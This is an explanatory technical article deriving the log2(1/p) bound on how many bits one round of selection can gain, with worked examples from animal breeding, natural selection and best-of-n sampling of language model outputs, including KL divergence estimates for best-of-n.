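# How many bits a round of selection can gain: the log2(1/p) bound in breeding, natural selection and best-of-n sampling

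## What is being counted: candidates, kept fractions and bits

If one round of selection keeps a fraction p of a set of candidates, the statistical make-up of the survivors can differ from that of the candidates by at most log2(1/p) bits (the unit of information theory). This limit, called the log2(1/p) bound, depends only on the fraction kept, so it applies equally to a breeder picking rams for next year's flock, to foxes catching the slower hares, and to software that draws several answers from a language model (a program that generates text by sampling from a probability distribution) and shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

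Suppose two parents have 16 offspring and 2 of the 16 survive to breed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, described this as 3 bits of selection pressure, where one bit is the ability to eliminate half the possibilities. Halving 16 three times leaves 2. In the bound, p is 2/16, or 1/8, so log2(1/p) is log2(8), which is 3.

Selection that keeps one candidate in eight can make a trait at most eight times as common among the survivors as it was among the candidates. A trait that 5% of the offspring carry can reach at most 40% among the survivors. The gain is the full 3 bits only if all the survivors have some property that only one offspring in eight had to begin with, such as a running speed in the top eighth. If the 14 deaths have nothing to do with any trait, the survivors are on average no different from the rest and the gain is zero. The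 actual gain can therefore be anywhere from zero to 3 bits.

### The vocabulary

Breeders, evolutionary biologists and people who work on language models use different words for the same few things. The table gives one word for each thing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | One item offered for selection | One of the 16 offspring, or one answer that a model has sampled |
| Round | One cycle of producing candidates, scoring them and keeping some | One generation of wheat, from sowing to the choice of seed |
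| Kept fraction (p) | The share of candidates that selection keeps, leaving out random losses | 2 of 16 offspring: p = 1/8 |
| Base distribution | The distribution of candidates before selection | The milk yields of a whole herd before the farmer picks any cows to breed from |
| Truncation selection | Keeping every candidate whose score is above a cut-off and none below it | A breeder keeps all ewes over 70 kg and no others |
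| Best-of-n sampling | Drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score | A program draws 8 summaries of an article and prints the top scorer |
| Rejection sampling | Drawing answers and keeping only those that pass a test; the pass rate is the probability that one answer passes | A program keeps the one solution in four that gives the right number: pass rate 1/4 |
| Distillation | Training a model to produce directly what selection picked out | After training on winning summaries, a model writes a similar one at the first attempt |
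| Expert iteration | Repeated rounds of sampling, selecting and training on the survivors | A team samples proofs, keeps the valid ones, trains on them and starts again |

Excluding random losses can change the answer. Suppose a storm kills 8 of the 16 offspring regardless of their traits, and predators then catch the 6 slowest of the remaining 8. Two animals still survive, but selection has kept 2 of 8 rather than 2 of 16, so p is 1/4 and the ceiling drops from 3 bits to 2. Counting only births and survivors isn't enough to distinguish the random deaths from the selective ones.

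For a language model, the base distribution depends on the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible completions, where a completion is the text a model generates in response to a prompt. When a program draws 8 answers to one prompt, the base distribution is the policy for that prompt alone.

### Surprisal and KL divergence

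The surprisal of an event is minus the log of its probability. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none.

Surprisal belongs to a single outcome. Selection usually changes the odds of many outcomes at once: as *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a tutorial post on the mathematics, puts it, one multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness and rescales the shares so that they add up to one. To measure the whole shift one needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each outcome, take the log of how much more probable it became, then average those logs over the new distribution. With P for the base distribution and Q for the distribution after selection,

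D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log2( Q(x) / P(x) ).

If a fair coin is altered to land heads 90% of the time, heads becomes 1.8 times as probable, and log2(1.8) is 0.848. Tails becomes one fifth as probable, and log2(0.2) is −2.322. The average of these logs, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or about 0.53 bits. For a coin altered to always land heads, the figure is 1 bit, which is also the surprisal of heads on the fair coin.

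Selection can produce that 90% coin if we write the results of many fair tosses on cards, then keep every heads card and one in nine tails cards. Nine tenths of the kept cards are now heads. The kept fraction is 5/9, so the ceiling is log2(1.8), or 0.85 bits. The gain is only 0.53 bits because the procedure discards many cards but still leaves some tails in the pile.

Two conventions can make published figures misleading to compare. The first is the order of P and Q, which matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Exchanging them for the fair coin and the 90% coin gives 0.74 bits. The second is the unit, since many authors use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

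### Four ways to count

Most disagreements about the bound begin when two people count different things but call both "bits". We can count at least four different things in the family of 16 offspring and 2 survivors.

Bits per survivor is the KL divergence of one kept candidate's distribution from the base distribution. It measures how much the trait distribution of a randomly chosen survivor differs from that of a random offspring. The log2(1/p) ceiling applies only to this count. For the family, the ceiling is 3 bits, and it remains 3 bits if a thousand families each raise 2 of their 16, because every survivor still comes from a distribution that selection has shifted by at most 3 bits. A summary page on the forum LessWrong makes the same point by assigning the 3 bits to the species as a whole, not to each couple.

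The number of bits is larger for the whole selected set. There are 120 ways to pick 2 animals out of 16, so a record of which two survived can carry up to log2(120), or 6.9 bits, and a thousand families would need a thousand such records. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, uses a story to distinguish this count from the previous one. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies in her cell and releasing the last generation. Her colleague Bob waits outside, catches one fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message. If Bob could catch many flies, Alice could write her message into the make-up of the population within a single generation, and each fly would carry only a tiny part of it. Watkins sets such "population codes" aside because he wants to explain how complex organisms evolve, and each organism has to contain the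 information needed to build it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give the general rule that the state of a population always contains at least as much information as one genotype drawn from it.

Bits per candidate is the information gained divided by the number of candidates scored. The result depends on which gain is used, so that must be stated. For the family, one survivor's 3 bits give 0.19 bits per candidate, while the whole set's 6.9 bits give 0.43. Bits per candidate tends to fall as selection becomes stricter. Keeping one candidate of 2 gives at most 1 bit per survivor, or half a bit per candidate, while keeping one of 1,024 gives at most 10 bits per survivor, or less than a hundredth of a bit per candidate.

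Bits can also be summed over the rounds of a repeated process, but the total depends on what each round's figure is measured against. Suppose a species starts with an even mix of blue and brown eyes, and each child copies the eye colour of a single parent. In each generation, all the blue-eyed animals survive, but only five in six of the brown-eyed ones do. Selection keeps 11/12 of the animals in the first generation, so it can gain at most 0.13 bits. This ceiling shrinks as brown eyes become rare, and the ceilings over all generations add up to 1 bit, which is the KL divergence of an all-blue population from the even mix. Adding up the KL divergence of each generation from the one just before it gives only about 0.06 bits. The totals differ because KL divergences between neighbouring generations do not add up to the divergence between the first and the last.

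### Two origins

In evolutionary theory, the idea goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined an organism's genetic information as the negative log of the probability that its genetic constitution would arise by chance (its surprisal). He showed that this information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one, and he estimated that higher animals had gained roughly 10^8 bits since the Cambrian began 500 million years ago. J. B. S. Haldane had already calculated how many deaths such a replacement requires, a quantity known as Haldane's cost. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura's insight was that this cost exactly equals the information gained, a relation that holds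 for asexual populations but fails when sexual reproduction shuffles genes between lineages.

Robert Worden used this to derive a speed limit for evolution in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the result: a species with N offspring per mating pair can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation over the long run, which is 3 bits when N = 16. Whether the limit holds under sexual reproduction is disputed, because the physicist David MacKay published a model in 1999 with a far higher rate.

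Worden's measure, however, differs somewhat from KL divergence. He measures how tightly a species' observable traits cluster, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype. Going from an even mix of eye colours to all blue is 1 bit on both measures. But if selection keeps the mean body weight at 50 kg and narrows the standard deviation from 10 kg to 5 kg, Worden counts 1 bit, while the KL divergence between the two bell curves is 0.46 bits.

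In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) drew N summaries from a language model, scored them with a second model trained on human preferences, and took the top scorer. To measure how far this procedure moves the output away from the original model, they gave the KL divergence as log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues later proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is an upper bound, not an equality. For N = 8, the 2020 paper lists 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits, compared with a maximum of 3 bits for keeping one candidate in eight.

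### What a bit of selection is not

Bits here measure the effect of selection, not storage capacity. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs and could store 6 × 10^9 bits, but Hledík and colleagues point out that much of that sequence is to some degree random. Their measure counts only how far selection has determined the sequence. Likewise, best-of-8 sampling doesn't change how much disk space a 500-word answer takes up.

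Bits of selection are easy to confuse with bits of storage. Yudkowsky warned readers that he did not mean "bits like bytes on a hard drive", but then used 1 bit of selection per generation and the rate of copying errors to derive a maximum of 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that the argument mixed two senses of information, and Yudkowsky replied that the bits were "very close to bits on a hard drive". Aaronson later accepted that the estimate rested on copying errors and was stronger than he had thought. Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the estimate, but it did not reproduce it, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation.

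Bits do not measure usefulness. A breeder who keeps the slowest eighth of a stable of racehorses gains 3 bits, the same as one who keeps the fastest eighth. Nor can the number of bits alone show how much faster the horses have become, because that also depends on how much their speeds varied before selection. Measuring adaptation itself requires a different quantity, and biologists have not agreed on one. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) argues for "reproductive information", but claims only a prima facie case for it.

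Counting correct genes gives yet another number. Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each equally likely to be good or bad, and selection raises the chance of a good version from 50% to 51% at every site. The average animal then has 100 more good sites. If the sites vary independently, each contributes only about 0.0003 bits to the KL divergence, which totals 2.9 bits for the whole genome. That is just under the 3-bit ceiling for a family that raises 2 of its 16 offspring. MacKay's model counted good sites, which partly explains why his rates were so much higher than Worden's.

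## Calculating the most that one round can gain

Calculating the gain from a round of selection requires knowing how likely each kind of candidate is to survive. Suppose half the hares in a field are fast and half are slow, and 70% of the fast ones but only 10% of the slow ones escape the foxes. Selection then keeps 40% of the hares, and fast hares go from 50% of the population to 87.5% of the survivors. The gain, measured as the KL divergence of the survivors from the original population, is 0.46 bits. The most that a round keeping 40% of the hares could gain is log2(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits.

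### Deriving the ceiling

Let P be the base distribution, Q the distribution of survivors, and a(x) the probability that selection keeps a candidate of type x. For the hares, a(fast) is 0.7 and a(slow) is 0.1. The proof has four steps.

1. The kept fraction p is the average of a(x) over all candidates: p = Σ P(x) a(x).
2. To find a type's share of the survivors, take the share of all candidates that both belong to the type and survive, and divide it by p. In symbols, Q(x) = P(x) a(x) / p.
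3. Type x has therefore become Q(x)/P(x) = a(x)/p times as common. No probability exceeds 1, so this ratio is never more than 1/p.
4. KL divergence is the average of log2(Q(x)/P(x)) over the survivors. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so D(Q‖P) ≤ log2(1/p).

*Selection As Noisy Channel* points out that the second step is Bayes' theorem, with the base distribution as the prior and survival as the evidence. Someone who sees that a hare has survived the foxes should raise the odds that it is fast by the same factor by which the foxes raised the ratio of fast to slow hares.

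The proof holds for any types, any number of them and any test, but it depends on the order of Q and P in the divergence. If the order is reversed, the divergence has no upper bound, and it is infinite whenever selection eliminates a type.

The same algebra gives the exact gain. The log of a(x)/p is log2(1/p) minus log2(1/a(x)), and averaging over the survivors gives

D(Q‖P) = log2(1/p) − (the average of log2(1/a(x)) over the survivors).

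The subtracted term is the surprisal of survival, averaged over the survivors. Seven eighths of the surviving hares had a 70% chance of surviving, a surprisal of 0.51 bits, and one eighth had a 10% chance, a surprisal of 3.32 bits. The average is 0.865 bits, and subtracting it from the ceiling gives the 0.46 bits given above.

The gain equals the ceiling only if the subtracted term is zero, so every survivor must have been certain to survive. Selection must therefore always keep some types and never keep the others. Truncation selection does this, as does any other deterministic yes-or-no test. van Erven and Harremoës (2012) give this case as their first example in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, where restricting a distribution to a set of outcomes produces a divergence of exactly minus the log of the set's probability.

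Their paper also contains a second way to derive the limit. Rényi divergences are a family of measures indexed by a number called the order, and KL divergence is the one of order 1. The divergence of order infinity is log2 of the largest factor by which any outcome became more probable. The third step of the proof limits that factor to 1/p, so this divergence is at most log2(1/p). van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as the order increases, so KL divergence is also at most log2(1/p). If selection keeps everything that passes a yes-or-no test and nothing else, the divergences of all orders are equal.

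### Soft selection

Selection is soft when some types have a chance of survival strictly between 0 and 1. All four rules in this table keep one candidate in eight, so each can gain at most 3 bits per round.

| Rule | Gain per survivor |
|---|---|
| Keep the whole top eighth and nothing else | 3 bits |
| Keep a random half of the top quarter and nothing else | 2 bits |
| Keep 65% of the top eighth and 5% of the rest | 1.08 bits |
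| Keep one candidate in eight at random | 0 bits |

The rule that keeps 65% and 5% gains less than clean truncation, even though nearly two thirds of its survivors come from the top eighth. Most of the shortfall comes from the other survivors, each of which had only a one in twenty chance of being kept, equivalent to 4.3 bits of surprisal.

Weak selection gains the smallest fraction of its ceiling. For the species with blue and brown eyes, the gain in the first generation is 0.006 bits, about a twentieth of the 0.13-bit ceiling. If the survival rate of the brown-eyed animals rises from five in six to eleven in twelve, the ceiling halves to 0.06 bits, but the gain drops to 0.0014 bits, less than a quarter of what it was. When the difference in survival is small, the ceiling is proportional to the difference, while the gain is proportional to its square. *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives the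 general approximation for weak selection, which is that the gain in nats is half the variance of log fitness.

Competition within a small group also makes selection soft, even if the contest itself involves no chance. Suppose the two fastest hares in every family of 16 always survive. A hare in the fastest eighth of the species can still die because two of its siblings are faster, and a mediocre hare can survive in a slow family. If the speeds are independent draws from one distribution, the gain is about 2.1 bits, well below the ceiling of 3. Picking the best 200 from a single group of 1,600 comes much closer to the ceiling, because the cut-off hardly varies between groups of that size.

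We often don't know every a(x), but partial knowledge can still lower the limit on the gain. If the best type survives with probability a_max, no type can become more than a_max/p times as common, so the gain is at most log2(a_max/p). For the hares this is log2(0.7/0.4), or 0.81 bits. The variance of relative fitness, which is each type's survival rate divided by the average rate, gives a tighter limit. If that variance is V, the divergence of order 2 is log2(1 + V), and KL divergence cannot exceed it. The hares have relative fitnesses of 1.75 and 0.25, so V is 0.5625 and the limit is 0.64 bits, compared with the true gain of 0.46.

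### Random losses

Random deaths, like those in the storm, do not count towards the kept fraction. If 12 of 16 offspring die by chance and selection then keeps 2 of the remaining 4, the ceiling is 1 bit, not 3. Random deaths favour no type, so the 4 survivors have, on average, the same make-up as the original 16, and only the selection that follows can change that average.

Random loss multiplies every type's chance of survival by the same factor, here 1/4. It multiplies the average chance by 1/4 too, so the factor cancels when a type's chance is divided by the average. This holds whether the random losses come before or after selection.

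In any one family, all the fast offspring may die by chance. Biologists call this kind of change genetic drift. It has no consistent direction and averages out over many families.

A loss is random in this sense only if it removes all types at the same rate. A server fault that deletes one answer in five, regardless of content, doesn't change the maximum gain. A time limit that cuts off long answers more often than short ones is a form of selection, even if nobody intended it, so the answers it removes count as rejected when calculating the kept fraction.

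We can rarely tell which deaths in the wild were due to selection and which to chance. The limit log2(a_max/p) can still be calculated from raw survival rates, because random deaths lower a_max and p by the same factor, which cancels. If 25% of the fastest animals survive (a_max) and 12.5% of all animals do (p), the limit is log2(2), or 1 bit. Hledík and colleagues write the same limit as log2(1/(1−L)), where L is the genetic load, the fraction by which average fitness falls short of the best fitness in the population. In this example, L is one half.

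The survival rate of the best type has to be estimated from many animals of that type. If the best type is defined as the individuals that happened to live, its survival rate is 100% and the calculation again counts every death as selective. Worden's log2(N/2) also counts every death as selective, which makes it a safe upper bound, but it can be far above the true gain. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* allows for this by putting mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, even though many have more than four young per pair, because selection does not perfectly remove all but the fittest.

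### Genes, traits and other parts of a candidate

A breeder who selects on one trait usually wants to know what happened to another trait, or to the underlying genes. The data-processing inequality limits these changes. If Y depends on X by a fixed rule, which may include chance, then the distribution of Y shifts by no more bits than the distribution of X. Here X is the whole candidate, and Y can be any part of it or anything that follows from it. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for Rényi divergences of every order from zero to infinity.

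It holds because going from X to Y can only merge or blur outcomes. Suppose a breeder keeps the tallest eighth of a field of wheat, a shift of 3 bits, and a certain gene goes from 20% of the plants to 50%, a shift of 0.32 bits. Some plants with the gene were short and were thrown away, while others were tall and stayed, so the gene became only 2.5 times as common, while plants in the selected height range became 8 times as common.

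Hledík and colleagues extend their rule about populations and genotypes to traits. Under the extended rule, a genotype contains at least as much information as any trait it produces. A limit on the population therefore limits both the genotype and the trait. The shift in a trait also gives a minimum for the shift in the genes, and it is far easier to measure.

The bound applies only if the rule that connects X to Y is the same before and after selection. If the breeder also gives the chosen plants more fertiliser, their yield may shift by more than 3 bits, but the excess comes from the fertiliser.

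The same inequality applies to noisy measurement. A farmer who keeps the top eighth of his rams by their readings on an unreliable scale makes a clean cut in the readings, which shift by the full 3 bits. The true weights shift by less, because the scale ranks some light rams above heavier ones. One can describe any soft selection as a clean cut on a partly random score.

When both of a child's parents are selected, the limit for the child is twice as high, because it inherits from two selected candidates. Suppose half the cattle in a herd are pure-bred black and half are pure-bred white. If they all mate at random, a quarter of the calves inherit black from both parents. A farmer who breeds only from the black cattle keeps half the herd, which is a shift of 1 bit per parent. Every calf then inherits black from both parents, and the increase from a quarter of the calves to all of them is a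 shift of 2 bits. For this reason, the general bound of Hledík and colleagues includes a factor k, which is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

### Bits per candidate

So far the counting has been per survivor. Anyone who pays for each candidate, in feed or in computing time, may prefer to know how much information each candidate yields. Selection gives a verdict on every candidate, either "kept" or "rejected", and the information in that verdict is at most the binary entropy of p:

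h(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1−p) log2(1/(1−p)).

The first term covers the survivors, which make up a fraction p of the candidates and have each shifted by up to log2(1/p) bits. The second term covers the rejected candidates, whose distribution has also moved away from the base distribution. With a clean cut, the total is exactly h(p).

| Kept fraction | Bits per survivor | Survivors' share per candidate | Rejects' share per candidate | Total per candidate |
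|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/e (0.37) | 1.44 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 1/8 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 1/100 | 6.64 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The total is highest when selection keeps half the candidates, because the verdict is then hardest to predict. But a breeder who sells the rejected animals, or a programmer who deletes the failed answers, uses only the survivors' share, p log2(1/p). Its derivative is zero when ln(1/p) = 1, so the share peaks at p = 1/e, or about 37%, where it equals log2(e)/e, or about 0.53 bits per candidate. The peak is quite flat, and keeping either one candidate in two or one in four still gives 0.5 bits. Among schemes that keep one candidate in n, where n is a whole number, one in three is best, at 0.528 bits.

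This optimum applies when the aim is to get the most bits from a fixed number of candidates and bits from different survivors can be added together. If the goal is a single champion racehorse, ten survivors with 1 bit each can't replace one survivor with 10 bits. Finding an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand candidates on average, so the yield per candidate is low.

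Under soft selection, the total is lower because whether a candidate is kept depends partly on chance. It equals h(p) minus the average of h(a(x)) over all candidates. 40% of the hares survive the foxes, and h(0.4) is 0.97 bits, but knowing whether a hare survived gives only 0.30 bits of information about whether it is fast or slow.

### Halving a population: 1 bit or n bits?

Some critics of the speed limit argue that killing half of a population of n animals yields n bits, not 1. One version of the argument is about sorting. Putting n animals in order of fitness takes about n log2(n) bits. If one already knows which animals are in the better half, sorting the two halves takes about n log2(n/2) bits. The division into halves has therefore supplied the difference, which is n bits.

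The arithmetic is right, and counting bits per candidate gives the same result. At p = 1/2 each verdict contains 1 bit, so n verdicts contain n bits, half from the survivors and half from the rejected animals. The total is slightly lower if exactly half must die, because the last few verdicts then follow from the others. For 100 animals, there are about 10^29 ways to pick 50 survivors, and log2 of that number gives 96.3 bits instead of 100.

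The same correction applies to the family of 16 with 2 survivors. Sixteen separate verdicts at p = 1/8 would contain 8.7 bits, but the record of which two survived contains 6.9. The difference of 1.8 bits is the surprisal of getting exactly 2 survivors from 16 separate verdicts, an outcome with a probability of 29%.

The set-level figure also depends on how the contest works. If the animals fight in pairs and each winner survives, half the population still dies, but a record of the winners holds only n/2 bits, one for each pair.

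Both figures for the halved population are therefore right. A record of who lived is n bits long, and the round can gain at most 1 bit per survivor.

Hledík and colleagues worked out how much of the larger figure a population can use. In a population of N individuals, the information in the population's state can grow by at most kNC bits per generation, where C is the KL divergence of selected parents from unselected ones. If half of 1,000 asexual animals are selected as parents, k and C are both 1, so the limit is 1,000 bits. A population comes near the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. They also considered the opposite extreme, in which a beneficial gene begins as a single copy and only its carrier may reproduce. With 100 individuals, C is log2(100), or 6.64 bits, and the limit for the population is 664 bits. The population actually gains 6.64 bits, the same as a single genotype,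 because every member of the next generation carries the same gene.

### When rounds add up

Suppose the candidates in each round are fresh draws from the distribution of the previous round's survivors, as when animals clone themselves without mutation. Each type's growth factors then multiply, so after two rounds type x is a₁(x)/p₁ × a₂(x)/p₂ times as common as at the start, which is at most 1/(p₁p₂). The total shift from the base distribution is therefore at most log2(1/p₁) + log2(1/p₂), the sum of the two ceilings. Three rounds that each keep half can gain at most 3 bits, the same as a single round that keeps an eighth.

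The total reaches that sum only if each round applies a strict pass-or-fail test to the survivors of the earlier rounds. Repeating a test adds nothing, because all the survivors have already passed it and the kept fraction is 1.

This also explains why, in the example of the blue-eyed and brown-eyed animals, the ceilings added up to 1 bit but the KL divergences from one generation to the next added up to only 0.06. The blue-eyed animals always survive, so their share grows by the full factor of 1/p in every generation. Over all generations it doubles, from one half to the whole population, and log2(2) is 1 bit. The divergence within each generation is lower because it is an average that includes the surviving brown-eyed animals, whose share is shrinking. The final population has no brown-eyed animals, so they don't lower the divergence between the beginning and the end.

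By the same argument, when a gene starts at frequency f and takes over an asexual population, the ceilings add up over the generations to log2(1/f), however strong or weak the selection. For a gene that starts in one animal out of 1,000, the total is about 10 bits. If its carriers leave 20% more offspring than the others, it goes from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population in about 76 generations. With a 1% advantage, it takes about 1,390. *Selection As Noisy Channel* derives the total for small advantages by adding up the genetic load over the generations, a sum known as Haldane's cost. The strength of selection cancels out because weaker selection produces less load per generation but takes proportionally more generations.

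The guarantee fails if something creates new variation between rounds, because later candidates can then include types absent from the base distribution. In Worden's hypothetical example, moles lost their eyes when a single gene switched off eye development, but kept the other genes for building an eye. If their descendants moved above ground, they could regain whole eyes within a few generations, much faster than log2(N/2) bits per generation would permit. Worden accepts such exceptions and claims his limit only as a long-term average.

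With mutation, the guarantee holds again if the selected line is compared with a control line that goes through the same mutations without selection, rather than with the original population. Mutation changes each animal separately and by the same rule in both lines, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the largest ratio between them. The difference between the two lines is therefore at most the sum of the ceilings.

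That argument requires each new candidate to come from one survivor by a fixed rule. It does not hold for recombination, which builds each child from two parents. In MacKay's model, as Worden quotes it, recombination raises the gain from about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone to the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. The argument can also fail when a language model is retrained on its own selected answers, because the new model may write answers that the old one would almost never have produced.

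The bound that Hledík and colleagues proved covers recombination, because it compares whole populations with and without selection and adds up kNC over the generations. The total gain can be far below that sum. In their simulations of a single gene with two versions, information built up until mutation and selection balanced, then stopped growing. Selection still had to remove harmful mutations in every generation to keep the information the population already had, which kept adding to the sum.

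## Calculating the figure for best-of-n sampling

A program that draws 8 summaries and prints the one with the highest score can gain at most 1.74 bits, well below the log2(1/p) bound of 3 bits for p = 1/8. Best-of-n sampling is a form of soft selection because the program compares each summary only with the others in its batch, as each hare competed only with its siblings.

### Deriving the formula

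Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's answers. If no two answers have the same score and each answer is very unlikely, the ranks of random answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An answer of rank u wins only if the other n−1 answers all rank lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). The average of this probability over all ranks is 1/n, which is the kept fraction. Dividing u^(n−1) by 1/n gives the density of the winner's rank, n u^(n−1). With n = 8, the very best answers become 8 times as common, those at u = 0.9 become 3.8 times as common, and those at u = 0.5 become one sixteenth as common.

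The gain is the ceiling minus the average surprisal of survival. Here that surprisal is (n−1) ln(1/u) nats, and ln(1/u) averages 1/n over the winners, so

gain = ln(n) − (n−1)/n nats, or log2(n) − 1.44 (n−1)/n bits.

| n | Ceiling, log2(n) | Gain in bits | Share of the ceiling | Gain per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 46% | 0.23 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 66% | 0.17 |
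| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 76% | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 86% | 0.008 |

The shortfall is 0.72 bits at n = 2 and rises towards 1.44 bits (one nat) as n grows, but never reaches it. The gain per candidate peaks at 0.23 bits when n = 5, less than half the 0.53 bits a clean cut can give.

### Where the missing bits go

Suppose a program draws two summaries, A and B, and A wins. Each was equally likely to win, so the result carries 1 bit, but part of that bit is about B. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence for A and B together equals the divergence for A alone plus the average divergence for B once A's score is known. The divergence for A alone is 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits are the information that B, which the program discards, scored below A.

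The same split works for any n. Naming the winner takes log2(n) bits. If the winner has rank u, each of the n−1 losers must lie between 0 and u instead of 0 and 1, which contributes ln(1/u) nats per loser. This contribution averages 1/n nats, so the losers account for (n−1)/n nats in total.

A fixed cut-off avoids this loss. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, in which a program keeps drawing until an answer reaches a score chosen in advance. This is truncation selection, so it reaches the bound of log2(1/w) bits, where w is the share of answers that qualify. At w = 1/8 it gains 3 bits for an average of 8 draws, compared with 1.74 bits for best-of-8. When w is unknown, the number of draws can be used to estimate the divergence. If the program stopped at draw M, the estimate in nats is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1), which equals the divergence when averaged over many runs.

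Keeping more than one answer also recovers most of the loss, provided the batch grows in proportion. Suppose a program keeps the top k of n answers and we look at one of them at random. The ceiling is log2(n/k). For a kept fraction of one in eight, the gain comes to:

- 1.74 bits when it keeps 1 of 8
- about 2.1 bits when it keeps 2 of 16
- about 2.7 bits when it keeps 16 of 128
- about 2.9 bits when it keeps 100 of 800.

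As with the hares, the cut-off varies less between larger batches. The shortfall is roughly 1.2/√k bits, so halving it requires batches four times as large.

### When answers repeat

An answer with probability 0.1 takes up a stretch of length 0.1 on the rank scale, but the derivation treated every answer as a single point. Best-of-n sampling favours the top of that stretch over the bottom. Both ends are the same text, so this part of the shift doesn't affect what the program prints.

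This is why ln(n) − (n−1)/n, long quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues proved this assuming finitely many possible answers, each with a different score. If an answer spans quantiles a to b of the score distribution, best-of-n selects it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and the exact divergence can be calculated from these probabilities.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n selects the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence is therefore 1 − h(1/2ⁿ) bits, where h is the binary entropy, and it never exceeds 1 bit. The table compares this divergence with the formula and with their proposed estimator, which is explained below.

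| n | Formula | Estimator | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.66 bits |
| 8 | 1.74 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.96 bits |
| 64 | 4.58 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |

The error is small when repeats are rare. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. With δ at one in a million, this bound is a negligible 0.0005 nats for n = 16, but for n = 1,024 it is 2.1 nats, or 3 bits, which is too loose to be of much use.

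Few people know δ for their model, but the theorem behind this bound has a sharper form that is easier to apply. It uses the probability that two independent draws give the same answer instead of δ. A batch of n answers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the error is at most four times the average number of identical pairs per batch. If identical pairs average one per hundred batches, the formula is too high by at most 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits.

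At the other extreme, the formula's error grows without limit. Let ε be the probability that a single draw produces the best possible answer. When nε is large, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at least about ln(nε) nats. Selection multiplies the best answer's probability by a larger factor than any other answer's, and that factor cannot exceed 1/ε, so the divergence is at most log2(1/ε) bits however many answers the program draws. If the best answer has probability 1/10, this limit is 3.3 bits, but the formula gives 4.6 bits for n = 64 and 8.6 for n = 1,024.

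The true divergence can also level off and then rise again. In an example chosen to show this, a model has five possible answers. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. A few dozen draws will nearly always include the best of the four common answers, which gives a divergence of about 2 bits. The divergence then barely changes until n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer begins to appear. As n grows further, the divergence approaches log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. The formula rises smoothly throughout, so it shows neither the plateau nor the second rise.

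Repeated answers matter for real models too, mostly on short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues sampled answers from Gemma 9B IT, an open model from Google, to four hand-picked prompts from a public set of instructions. They scored the answers first by probability under the model and then by brevity. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave a value well above the true divergence at around n = 20.

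### Estimating the true figure

The exact calculation needs the rank and probability of every possible answer, which is out of reach for a language model. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only the probability ε that the original model gives to the winning answer. The model can supply this number itself, as the product of the probabilities of the successive pieces of text (tokens) in the answer. With s = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ, the chance that the answer turns up at least once in n draws, the estimate in nats is

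d(ε) = (1−s) [ ln(n) + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + s ln(s/ε).

The expression treats the winner as one block at the top of the rank scale and everything below it as a continuum. For a very rare winner, the result is close to ln(n) − (n−1)/n. When nε is large, it approaches ln(1/ε).

If ε is the probability of the best possible answer, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. In practice, the best answer in a batch may not be the best possible one. The estimate therefore sets ε to the probability of the batch's best answer and averages d(ε) over batches. This average is conjectured never to be below the true divergence. There is no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases produced no exception. Averaging matters because the estimate can vary widely when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some batches.

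Averaging ln(s/ε) over the winners instead gives a proven bound. This works well when answers repeat often, but when they are rare the result is close to ln(n), which is up to one nat too high.

### Tied scores

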